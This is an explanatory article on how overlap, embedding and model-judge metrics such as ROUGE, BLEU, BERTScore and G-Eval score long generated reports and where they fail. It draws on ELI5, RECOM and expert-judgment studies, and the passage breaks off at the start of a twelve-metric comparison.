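# What standard text-generation metrics capture and miss in detailed reports

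## How the standard scores are computed

Text-generation metrics give machine-written text a numerical score so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read everything. Most metrics compare the text being tested, called the candidate, with a text that a person wrote for the same task, called the reference. Overlap metrics, of which ROUGE and BLEU are the best known, count the words and phrases that the two texts share. Embedding metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words. Model judges, common since about 2023, are language models prompted to grade the text, and they can do so without a reference.

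Researchers developed these scores mostly on short texts, such as translated sentences, image captions and summaries of news articles. A report of several pages is harder to score because two competent analysts writing about the same flood will open differently, order the material differently and leave out different things, and both reports may be good. There is no single right report, so differing from the reference is not in itself a fault. Translations of a sentence also vary, though less, and a handful of references covers some of the acceptable versions, but nobody can write enough references to do that for a ten-page report.

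### Counting shared words

Overlap metrics begin by cutting each text into tokens, which here means words and numbers. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens: "flood" is a unigram, "the flood" a bigram. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. A candidate consisting of one correct word has perfect precision and dreadful recall, so evaluators often combine the two into F1, a kind of average that stays low when either part is low:

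F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE, which Lin (2004) presented for scoring summaries, is a family of such counts. ROUGE-N is the recall of n-grams:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams ÷ all n-grams in the reference

A candidate gets no extra credit for repeating a word more often than the reference does. If the reference contains "flood" once, a candidate that uses it fifty times gets credit for one match. Current software usually reports precision and F1 alongside recall.

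ROUGE-L replaces fixed runs of words with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

recall = LCS ÷ m, precision = LCS ÷ n, F1 = 2 × LCS ÷ (m + n)

An example from Lin's slides shows why word order matters. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Both candidates share three of the four reference words and one of the three bigrams, so they get the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, even though the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is "police the gunman" for the first candidate and "the gunman" for the second, so their recalls are 3/4 and 2/4.

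BLEU comes from machine translation and starts from precision. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe the calculation. For each n from 1 to 4, the software counts the candidate's n-grams that occur in a reference, caps the count for each n-gram at the largest number found in any single reference, and divides by the candidate's total. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. BLEU is their geometric mean, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

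BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the candidate's length and r is the reference's. The penalty lowers the scores of candidates that are too short, as recall does in ROUGE. Papineni and colleagues avoided ordinary recall because they allowed several references per sentence, each with its own choice of words, and a translation that used all of those words would be bad. They also computed the precisions and the penalty over a whole test set, so that a single short sentence would have little effect on the score. BLEU is unreliable on one short text because if no run of four words matches, p₄ is zero and so is the whole product, unless the software adds a small correction.

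### A wrong number against an honest rewording

Take this sentence as the reference:

"The flood killed 12 people and displaced 3000 families in the northern district"

The reference sentence has 13 words, counting "the" twice, and therefore 12 bigrams. Suppose a candidate changes only the death toll, from 12 to 120. Twelve of the 13 words still match, so ROUGE-1 is 12/13, or 0.92. Those 12 words are in the same order, so the longest common subsequence is 12 and ROUGE-L is also 12/13. The change breaks two bigrams, "killed 12" and "12 people", so ROUGE-2 is 10/12, or 0.83. Eight of the 11 three-word runs and 6 of the 10 four-word runs still match. BLEU is then the fourth root of 12/13 × 10/12 × 8/11 × 6/10, about 0.76.

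Now take a candidate that keeps both figures:

"Twelve residents died and 3000 households across the north were forced to leave"

This sentence also has 13 words. Three of them match: "and", "3000" and one "the". "Twelve" does not match "12", and "north" does not match "northern". ROUGE-1 is 3/13, or 0.23. The three matching words come in the same order in both sentences, so ROUGE-L is also 3/13. No two neighbouring words match, so ROUGE-2 and BLEU are both 0.

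Both candidates are exactly as long as the reference, so precision, recall and F1 are equal for each candidate, and switching between these measures doesn't change the result. A careful editor might object that the rewording doesn't mention the flood, but its figures are correct. The other sentence gives ten times the correct number of deaths, yet scores four times as high on ROUGE-1.

### Comparing word vectors

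Embedding metrics are an attempt to repair the half of this problem that concerns rewording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a token, and tokens with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, takes its embeddings from BERT or a related language model, which computes each token's vector in the light of the surrounding sentence. "Bank" thus gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". The software then measures the cosine similarity of every reference token with every candidate token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Each token keeps only its best match in the other text, and the score averages those best matches. With reference tokens xᵢ and candidate tokens yⱼ:

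Recall = the mean, over all xᵢ, of the highest cosine(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Precision = the mean, over all yⱼ, of the highest cosine(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 combines precision and recall as before. If a four-word reference had best matches of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.99, recall would be their mean, 0.94. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence than common ones.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference. Vectors can connect "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign".

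Scores could in theory range from −1 to 1, but in practice they fall in a narrow band near the top, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They average the score over a million random pairs of sentences to get a baseline b, then replace each score R with (R − b) ÷ (1 − b), which doesn't change the ranking of texts. With a baseline of 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.92 becomes 0.60.

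Vectors may not help detect a wrong number. "12" and "120" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so there is little reason to expect their vectors to lie far apart. In *AgentsEval*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the flood example on medical imaging reports. They compared the originals with paraphrases that kept the meaning and with versions that had altered facts. For the findings sections of chest CT reports, heavy paraphrases scored 8.0 on BLEU, 49.4 on ROUGE-1 and 89.2 on BERTScore, each out of 100. Versions in which about 90% of the statements were wrong scored higher, at 39.7, 64.7 and 92.2. The wrong versions also scored higher for eye-imaging reports. In the reports' impression sections, however, faithful paraphrases scored slightly higher on BERTScore than versions with the most severe errors, 90.7 to 90.0.

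The scores fell as errors accumulated, from 97.9 to 95.0 to 92.2 on BERTScore for the CT findings. The metric therefore responds to errors when the rest of the wording is unchanged. But it responds at least as strongly to harmless rewording, so a reader cannot tell from a single score of 92 whether errors or rewording produced it.

Two other neural metrics, BLEURT and BARTScore, also appear often in the literature. BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is a version of BERT trained first on about 6.5 million artificially altered sentence pairs and then on human quality ratings. It predicts the rating a person would give a candidate sentence when comparing it with its reference. BARTScore (Yuan and Neubig, 2021) uses the text-generating model BART to measure how likely the candidate is given the reference. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022)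 describes the score as the average log-probability that BART assigns to the candidate's tokens.

### Asking a model for a grade

A model judge scores text by following instructions in a prompt. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely adopted procedure, and its prompt for coherence is typical. It instructs the model to rate one summary of a news article on one criterion. It defines coherence, scored from 1 to 5, as "the collective quality of all sentences", and adds that a summary should build from sentence to sentence instead of heaping up related information. The model then writes evaluation steps, which become part of the prompt: read the article, compare the summary with it, and assign a score. The prompt ends with the article and the summary, and the model fills in a form with a number.

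Models asked for a grade tend to return whole numbers, and often the same one, so that a great many texts tie on 3. Liu and colleagues got finer scores by weighting each possible grade by the probability the model attaches to it:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

If a model puts 10% on grade 2, 60% on grade 3 and 30% on grade 4, the score is the probability-weighted average, 3.2. Probabilities were not available for GPT-4, the stronger of the two models used, so they were estimated from how often it gave each grade in 20 runs of each prompt.

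The model itself wrote the prompt's second evaluation step, in which the judge checks whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points, and then whether it presents them in a clear and logical order. The first check is for coverage, so a well-organised summary with a gap could lose marks for coherence, and a user who saw only the score would not know why.

On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 matched the human coherence ratings more closely than older metrics did. Its rank correlation with them was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.45 for BARTScore, 0.28 for BERTScore and 0.13 for ROUGE-L. The G-Eval paper also reports a bias toward summaries by GPT-3.5, which received higher average scores than summaries by professional writers even when human judges preferred the writers' summaries.

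In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) still used G-Eval to score the coherence, relevance and fluency of long answers. But when they asked newer models to choose between answers, they showed that small edits that preserved the meaning could change the models' choices.

### What length does

Length affects each of these scores differently. The table uses variations on the flood sentence to show the arithmetic for overlap metrics. The short candidate is "The flood killed 12 people". The padded candidate is the full reference followed by 13 words that match nothing in it. These words could still form a true sentence about the relief effort.

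| Candidate | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "120" for "12" | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Honest rewording | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Short, 5 words | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Padded, 26 words | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Every n-gram in the short candidate is correct, but its BLEU score is only 0.20 because of the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 13/5) = e^(−1.6). Padding doesn't lower the other candidate's recall, which ignores added text, but it halves the precision. In general, a candidate twice or half as long as its reference cannot get an F1 above 2/3, however good it is. A team that scores long reports by ROUGE recall therefore rewards length, while a team that uses F1 penalises any system that writes more or less than the reference writer did.

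An error also lowers the score less in a longer text. In the 13-word sentence, the false death toll is one word in 13, so it lowers ROUGE-1 by about 8 points out of 100. In a 2,000-word report that mentions the toll once, the same mistake lowers the score by 0.05 points. Changing "a" to "the" can lower it just as much. Common words also raise the score regardless of topic. If two 2,000-word reports each contain "the" 120 times, that word alone adds 6 points to ROUGE-1. Such effects help explain how ROUGE-L could score off-topic text above human answers in a test on questions from Reddit.

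ROUGE-L also penalizes reordering in long documents, because it counts only the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If a candidate contains exactly the reference's text with the two halves swapped, ROUGE-1 stays at 1 and ROUGE-2 barely changes, but ROUGE-L, computed over the whole text, drops to about one half. That penalty would be fair for a story, but a situation report can often cover shelter and health in either order without bothering readers.

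BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. A longer candidate gives each reference token more possible matches, which tends to raise recall even when the extra material is irrelevant. Irrelevant material tends to lower precision, which is averaged over all the candidate's tokens. BARTScore also averages over tokens, so a single false figure affects the score less as the text gets longer.

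BERTScore's input limit matters more for reports than any of this. According to PyPI's *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the standard package, the score is undefined for inputs longer than 510 tokens with BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, which accept 512 tokens including two markers. The package truncates anything longer. Its default model for English is a RoBERTa model, so the limit applies by default. Lightning AI's *BERT Score* describes the same truncation in the TorchMetrics library, where the default maximum is 512 tokens.

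These tokens are pieces of words, and 510 of them make up somewhat under 400 words of ordinary English, or about the first page. For a 2,000-word report, the default score therefore compares only the first fifth of the candidate with the opening of the reference. Everything after that could be missing or invented without changing the score. The package's notes recommend XLNet, a model that accepts much longer inputs. An evaluator can also score the report section by section and average the results, but must first match the candidate's sections to the reference's. A published BERTScore for long reports means little unless the researchers state which of these approaches they used.

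### Five properties that one score can blur

A claim is factually correct if it is true, and grounded if a given source supports it. Suppose a ministry's bulletin puts a flood's death toll at 12, and a coroner later establishes that it was 15. A checker that has only the bulletin will pass a report that cites it for a toll of 12, which is grounded but false, and fail a report that cites it for 15, which is true but ungrounded.

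Coverage is the share of the expected content that the report contains, and detail is how specific that content is. "Several people died and many families had to leave" covers both halves of the reference sentence with almost no detail, while "The flood killed 12 people" is detailed but covers only half. Coherence is whether the parts follow from one another and form an organised whole without contradiction. A report that gives 12 deaths in its summary and 120 in its annex is incoherent, which a reader can tell without knowing the true figure. A report that wrongly says 120 throughout may still be coherent.

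None of the standard scores isolates any one of these. Recall-based overlap comes closest to measuring coverage, since it measures how much of the reference reappears, but the reworded flood sentence had a recall of 0.23 despite nearly full coverage. Precision doesn't measure accuracy, because it penalizes a true statement that is missing from the reference just as much as an invented one. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 articles on fact-checking with language models, concludes that neither word overlap nor semantic similarity measures factual correctness. Evaluators who want to measure it have turned to methods that split a text into single claims and check each one.

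In SummEval and related collections, "consistency" means agreement with the source article (grounding), not whether a summary contradicts itself. Liu and colleagues report how well various metrics matched human judgments of consistency on two sets of news summaries. On the set whose summaries stay closer to the article's wording, BERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.51 with those judgments. On the other set, where the summaries reword freely, its correlation was 0.01 and ROUGE-L's was −0.01. A similarity score can therefore look like a decent test of grounding when systems copy the source but fail when they paraphrase, as report-writing models often do.

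Jahan and colleagues more sensibly measured the properties separately. They scored long answers on nine criteria, using different tools for coherence, completeness, specificity, factuality and others. They then fitted a simple statistical model to a sample of 5,074 pairs of answers to see which criteria predicted the answer people preferred. Coherence and completeness carried the most weight, and factuality and specificity carried moderate weight. Readers choosing between two answers mostly do not look up the facts, so a metric could follow human preferences closely and still be a poor guide to whether a report is true.

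### How researchers test a metric

Testing a metric against human judgments or known errors is called meta-evaluation. The simplest statistic is pairwise accuracy. Human judges pick the better of two texts, and the researcher counts how often the metric gives that text the higher score, which random scores would do about 50% of the time.

Rank correlations extend the idea to a longer list. Suppose experts rank five reports from 1 to 5, and a metric ranks the same reports 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's correlation, written ρ, works from the difference d between the two ranks of each report:

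ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Four reports are out by one place, so the sum is 4, and with n = 5 the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's correlation, written τ, counts pairs. Five reports make ten pairs, of which the metric orders eight as the experts do and two the other way round:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs = (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6

The pairwise accuracy for the same data is 80%. Without ties, τ is twice the accuracy minus one, so a τ of 0.2 is the same result as an accuracy of 60%, though it looks weaker. Pearson's correlation, also common, uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they follow a straight line.

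Ties can distort the comparison. When Liu and colleagues removed the probability weighting from G-Eval, GPT-4's whole-number grades produced many ties, and the average τ on SummEval rose from 0.42 to 0.45. They warn against reading this as an improvement. Some versions of Kendall's formula partly exclude tied pairs, so a metric can raise its τ by giving equal scores to the texts that are hardest to separate.

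A bigger source of misunderstanding is the level at which researchers compute the correlation. At system level, they average the metric scores and the human ratings over each system's texts, then check whether the metric ranks the systems as the human ratings do. At report level (for translation, sentence level), they check whether it ranks individual texts as the ratings do. Averaging cancels a lot of noise, so ranking systems is much easier. For German-to-English translation in the 2018 edition of an annual contest, Zhang and colleagues report system-level Pearson correlations with human judgments of 0.97 for BLEU and above 0.99 for BERTScore. For single sentences in the same contest and language pair, Sellam and colleagues report Kendall correlations of 0.32 for a sentence version of BLEU and 0.42 for BERTScore. The two statistics are not on the same scale, but the system-level figures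 don't show how often these metrics misjudge a single sentence.

BLEU's early reputation rested on system-level results. Papineni and colleagues compared it with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations and found a correlation of 0.99 with the judges who spoke only English. The comparison covered only five systems, two of which were human translators, so a metric could achieve much of that correlation just by distinguishing human translations from those of 2002 software. Later systems are much closer in quality, and Sellam and colleagues cite repeated findings that overlap metrics correlate poorly with human judgment in such cases. A reader deciding whether to trust a single report needs report-level evidence.

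All of this takes the human judgments as the standard, so it matters whether the judges agree with one another. Raw agreement misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each call 90% of reports acceptable and agree on 85% of them. Had they labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

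kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.03 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently, which makes it more stable when one label is much more common than the others. For these two reviewers it is 0.82, so an agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing which statistic was used. Jahan and colleagues report AC1 values of 0.65 and 0.55 for annotators deciding just whether a question calls for a long answer. Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa but handles any number of judges and graded scales. It is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

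Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval favoured GPT-3.5 summaries over those by professional writers. On these summaries, human judges agreed about which was better barely more than chance would predict (alpha = 0.07). The paper gives this low agreement as one possible explanation for G-Eval's preference and a real bias in the model as the other. With human labels that noisy, even an excellent metric would show a low correlation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap is due to the metric.

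## Reddit explanations: when ROUGE-L preferred off-topic answers

One way to test a metric without relying on noisy human labels is to use it to score plainly worthless answers. If they get respectable scores, the metric has a problem that can't be due to disagreement between judges. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) ran this test on ROUGE-L in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, after their own system had topped a leaderboard that relied on the metric.

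Their questions came from ELI5 (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Users ask questions such as how jellyfish function without brains, and others answer in simple language. The dataset has about 272,000 questions, with answers averaging 130 words. These answers are far shorter than a report, but, as with reports, the same question can have many good answers. The most upvoted answer serves as the reference, and 63% of the questions have at least one other answer that readers rated well.

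Fan and colleagues already thought that ROUGE could rank models of similar design, but not compare a system that writes its own sentences with one that copies sentences from web pages. Their best writing system scored 28.9 on ROUGE-1, and their copying system scored 23.5. But when the researchers checked answers against the source documents, they found only 19% of the written answers fully accurate, compared with 40% of the copied ones.

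### A top score with random documents

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) included ELI5 in a benchmark of eleven datasets that all draw on one snapshot of Wikipedia. Entrants upload their answers, and a server scores them against hidden human answers. For ELI5, the headline score is ROUGE-L, but an answer gets zero if the first page the system retrieved is not one that annotators had marked as useful for the answer. The annotators barely agreed on which pages were useful (kappa = 0.1).

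The system Krishna and colleagues entered retrieves seven Wikipedia passages and gives them, with the question, to a language model trained on old books and then on ELI5. On the hidden test set, it scored 23.2 on plain ROUGE-L, compared with 17.4 for BART+DPR and 14.1 for RAG, two published systems that also combine a retriever with a language model. It also led on the main score.

The researchers then replaced the retrieved passages with random Wikipedia paragraphs, without retraining the model. A system that relied on its sources should have done much worse. On the validation questions, whose human answers are public, ROUGE-L fell from 24.42 to 24.20.

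This could mean that the model ignored its documents, or that ROUGE-L was too crude to detect that the answers had become worse. Krishna and colleagues therefore asked people to compare the two kinds of answer. The raters preferred the answers written with relevant passages in 40% of cases and those written with random passages in 33%, and called the rest ties. With a setting that makes the model's word choices more varied, they slightly preferred the answers written with random passages, by 37% to 31%. So the documents made little difference. Word overlap with the retrieved passages also barely changed, from 52.3% for the normal answers to 51.2% for answers that the model wrote without those passages.

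The benchmark could not detect this because it measured whether the system found a useful page and whether the answer resembled a human one, but not whether the answer used the page. A report could likewise have a good bibliography and a good ROUGE score without being based on its sources.

*Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the control on ELI5 questions with two later models, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, without fine-tuning either on the dataset. Relevant documents changed the answers more than random ones did. Human annotators found that a set of relevant documents supported 85% of the sentences GPT-3.5 wrote with those documents, and 22% of those it wrote with none. Ignoring the sources therefore appears to be a fault of the 2021 system and its training, but this doesn't make ROUGE-L a better measure of answer quality.

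### Repeating the question five times

To interpret a ROUGE-L score of 24, Krishna and colleagues scored two kinds of answer that make no attempt at the task: the question itself repeated five times, and a random human-written answer from the training set about something else. They also scored human answers to the right question. ELI5 has about 12 of these per question on average, and a candidate's score is its best match with any of them. For the human score, the researchers compared the longest answer with the others.

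| Answer to the validation questions | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART+DPR | 18.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| Best-matching pair of human answers | 26.2 |

Repeating the question beat both published systems and scored within 1.2 points of the longest human answer. It did less well on the hidden test set, scoring 16.9, above RAG but slightly below BART+DPR.

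The new system outscored the longest human answer by 3.2 ROUGE-L points, but in 203 comparisons volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with 18% ties. When asked which answer was more correct and sensible, they chose the human one 65 times and the system's twice, with 19 ties. They said afterwards that the two answers were often equally fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

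Most of these volunteers were computer science students, who often didn't know the subjects and found the long answers tiring to compare. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that they were not experts and that the study tested no automatic metric besides ROUGE. A later comparison with expert judges helped to fill these gaps. Still, the students' fatigue is unlikely to explain a margin of 68 to 14.

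The human score in the table is probably a little low. A human answer has one fewer reference to match because it can't be compared with itself. Reddit users can also read earlier replies before writing, and may deliberately say something different. The best-matching pair of human answers scored 26.2, higher than the system, although choosing the pair by its score inflates that figure. These points weaken the claim that the system "beat" human writers on ROUGE-L, but they don't explain why a repeated question scored 20.

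Random answers scored lower than human ones on average, 16.2 to 21.2, so ROUGE-L is somewhat sensitive to the topic. But the order can reverse on a single question. One user asked about protecting electronics from an electromagnetic pulse. A human answer, which explained that a metal container works without grounding if it conducts and has no gaps, scored 18.6. An unrelated training answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" scored 19.4. The highest score, 24.8, went to an answer the system wrote from random documents. That answer mentions a Faraday cage and then repeats that shielding is expensive.

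### Where the points came from

ROUGE-L preferred off-topic answers partly because answers reuse words from their questions. Anyone explaining how jellyfish live without brains will write "jellyfish" and "brains", so a generated answer can match those words in a reference answer by copying the question. In answers from Krishna and colleagues' system, 13.4% of the nouns and numbers also appeared in the question, compared with 8.3% in human answers.

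A random training answer has fewer of these words, but it is written in the forum's conversational style, is about the right length, and contains many common words that raise overlap scores regardless of topic.

Answer length also affects ROUGE-L. The system's answers averaged 187 words, while sample answers from a public demonstration of a BART model averaged 59. When Krishna and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each answer, ROUGE-L fell from 24.4 to 17.4, still higher than RAG scored with whole answers. Keeping the first half gave 23.4, and repeating that half to restore the original length added only 0.2 points, which left the score below that of the full answers. The researchers suspect that longer output explains part of their lead over the BART-based systems.

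A more basic problem is that a question can have many acceptable answers. Two good explanations of what causes traffic may share little except the question's words and common English words, which worthless answers can also contain. Human answers therefore get low ROUGE-L scores when compared with each other, and those scores are close to the score for repeating the question.

### Questions already in the training set

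Fan and colleagues tried to keep similar questions out of the validation and test sets by comparing their words, but many paraphrases remained. Krishna and colleagues gave crowd workers 300 validation questions, each with the seven training questions that their retriever rated most similar. For 81% of the validation questions, the workers found at least one that asked approximately the same thing. Agreement between workers was only fair (a kappa of 0.29), so the exact percentage is uncertain, but all 300 had at least one training question on a similar topic.

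Because of this overlap, the random-document experiment cannot show whether the model was unable to use the Wikipedia documents or did not need them, since it may have already trained on an answer to nearly the same question. The overlap also allows copied answers to score well. Returning the longest answer to any of the seven similar training questions scored 21.1, higher than either RAG or BART+DPR and almost as high as the longest human answer.

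Oddly, the overlap hardly affected the new system's ROUGE-L. The system scored 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on those without, though only 53 questions had none. Memorised answers may have given it no advantage, or ROUGE-L may have been too coarse to show one. The problem remains because researchers still use ELI5. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), for example, took both training and test questions from it.

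### RECOM: real answers against shuffled ones

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) avoided this overlap by using 15,000 posts from another Reddit forum, AskReddit, written in September 2025, at least nine months after the training cutoffs of the models it tested. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question in under 50 words. The researchers then dropped every question that any model had declined to answer, which left 11,528 questions with a median of 14 direct human replies each.

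Every generated answer was scored with ROUGE-L twice, once against the replies to its own question and once against the replies to a different question. The answer's length and style are the same both times, so any drop in the second score must come from the mismatch between question and answer. The second score is the baseline, the score to expect from an off-topic answer.

The researchers also tested how well each metric separated the five models. They measured both kinds of separation with Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The table shows the range of the five models' average scores and the floor. MoverScore measures how far one text's word vectors would have to move to match the other's, and it can be negative.

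| Metric | Own question | Shuffled | Largest d between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8 to 86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.2 | 0.53 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8 | −6.7 | 0.37 |
| Cosine of sentence vectors | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 |

The metric in the last row uses one vector for the whole text instead of one per token. It separated real pairs from shuffled ones best, with a d of about 2, but gave all five models nearly the same score. BERTScore precision separated the models most, but its d for real against shuffled pairs was only about 0.8. ROUGE and MoverScore came in between. Krishnappa and colleagues call this a validity–discrimination tradeoff, because the metrics that best detect whether an answer fits its question are worst at telling one system from another. They suggest, but did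 not test, that this happens because training sentence encoders pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart, which may leave five relevant answers in almost the same place.

Length accounts for much of the apparent tradeoff. BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly by answer length, from the shortest, at 12 words per answer, to the longest, at 33. When the researchers removed the effect of word count, the largest difference between models (d) fell from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision and from 0.53 to 0.11 for F1. MoverScore separated the models less to begin with, but it kept nearly all of that separation, at 0.34. BERTScore therefore looks weak at both tasks, rather than strong at one and weak at the other.

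The five models may also have been about equally good, in which case a metric should give them equal scores. RECOM has no human ratings to settle this. Three language models used as judges gave answers to the right question an average relevance rating above 4 out of 5, and shuffled answers about 1.2. But their ratings also differed little between the five models on how well the answers reflected the human replies. The study is therefore better evidence about whether metrics separate relevant answers from shuffled ones than about whether they miss real differences in quality. Separating the two doesn't show that a metric detects errors, since an answer can be on topic and false.

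### Floors and ceilings

Both studies imply that a score means little unless one knows what a worthless text and a competent person would score on the same data with the same software. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports BERTScore F1 values of 83.3 to 84.8 and describes them as "high semantic alignment". In RECOM, answers to the wrong question averaged 84.2. The comparison is rough because the score for a worthless text varies with the dataset and the number of references, but it shows that a score of 84 is not impressive by itself.

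The rule also applies to scores that use no reference. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and people usually take lower values as a sign of fluency. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), ungrammatical word lists and repeating loops matched or beat trained models on perplexity and a simple measure of word variety. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, recommends simple statistical baselines, comparisons between groups of people, and random shuffling for similarity scores. Developers who compare language models only with one another may not notice that all of them do worse than a trivial method.

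Ceilings need more care than floors because the people who set them may not write good answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that searches the web before answering ELI5 questions. People preferred its answers to the most upvoted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The figure for Krishna and colleagues' system was 23%, counting each tie as half. Later systems may therefore deserve to score above Reddit's users. Nakano and colleagues note that many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and they put more trust in comparisons with people they hired to research and write answers. A high score for a machine could mean that it writes better than the human or that the metric is faulty, and only a separate comparison by readers can show which.

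For a flood report, a suitable floor would be the score of the same agency's report on a different flood, with the place names changed. In radiology, it could be the score of a standard normal report written without looking at the scan. The ceiling would be the score of a second analyst's report on the same event, measured against the first analyst's. These checks require one extra analyst and very little computing. If the report on the wrong flood scores 40 and the second analyst's report scores 43, a system's score of 42 is not worth reporting.

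## Expert comparisons of long answers: twelve metrics tested

ROUGE-L's failure on Reddit answers left open whether other metrics do better and whether experts would judge the answers differently. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. They hired 13 people with at least a bachelor's degree in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing or history. For each question in their own field, the experts chose the better of two answers and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which took 15 to 30 minutes. The 260 judgments, covering 140 pairs of answers, cost $845.

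The questions were recent posts from two Reddit forums. Experts compared a highly upvoted Reddit answer with one by GPT-3 in 75 pairs, and with a less popular Reddit answer in the other 65. They preferred GPT-3's answer about 62% of the time, but this varied from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history, where the human answers averaged 356 words. These percentages are rough because each field had only 10 to 15 GPT-3 comparisons.

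The experts also disagreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.40 in economics and 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues point out that one expert may value a complete answer and another a clear one, so they don't treat the disagreement as carelessness. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem with research reports, where most scores for single aspects had little relation to experts' overall preferences.

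### What experts and crowdworkers looked for

Xu and colleagues analysed 50 explanations from the experts and 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers for WebGPT. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The experts chose an answer for its completeness in 12 explanations, and the crowdworkers did so in 6. The crowdworkers were more likely to choose an answer for its conciseness or specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easier to follow.

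One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave a hormonal and an environmental cause over one that gave a single theory, but noted that both left out genetics. A crowdworker could see that one answer was longer or more specific, but would need to know the subject to notice that genetics was missing.

The comparison between the groups is not entirely fair, because they judged different questions and the experts wrote about three times as much. The experts' form also asked them to point out factual errors and unanswered parts of the question, which probably accounts for some of the extra mentions. But the crowdworkers generally checked facts against a few retrieved documents, so they could easily miss an error that those documents didn't cover.

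An overall verdict doesn't show why a reader preferred one answer to another. If one flood report is short and correct, and another covers every sector but gives the wrong death toll, two readers may choose differently, and the data will show only that they disagreed. A later project, *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024), therefore asked experts in seven fields to mark the faulty passages in answers to 698 questions.

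Asking about named attributes may also make judges more consistent, though the evidence is mixed. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 171 pairs of model judges and found that, among stable verdicts only, every pair agreed more on attributes than on which text was better overall. With a single reading per judge, agreement was nearly the same, at 76.5% on attributes and 76.7% on overall preference.

### Twelve metrics and the longer answer

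For the metric test, Xu and colleagues added the human judgments from WebGPT and from Krishna and colleagues' 2021 study. This gave them 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, 854 of coherence and 469 of factuality. They tested ROUGE, BERTScore, BLEURT, BARTScore, five other existing metrics, and three models they trained on WebGPT's preference data. They also tested a rule that picks the longer answer.

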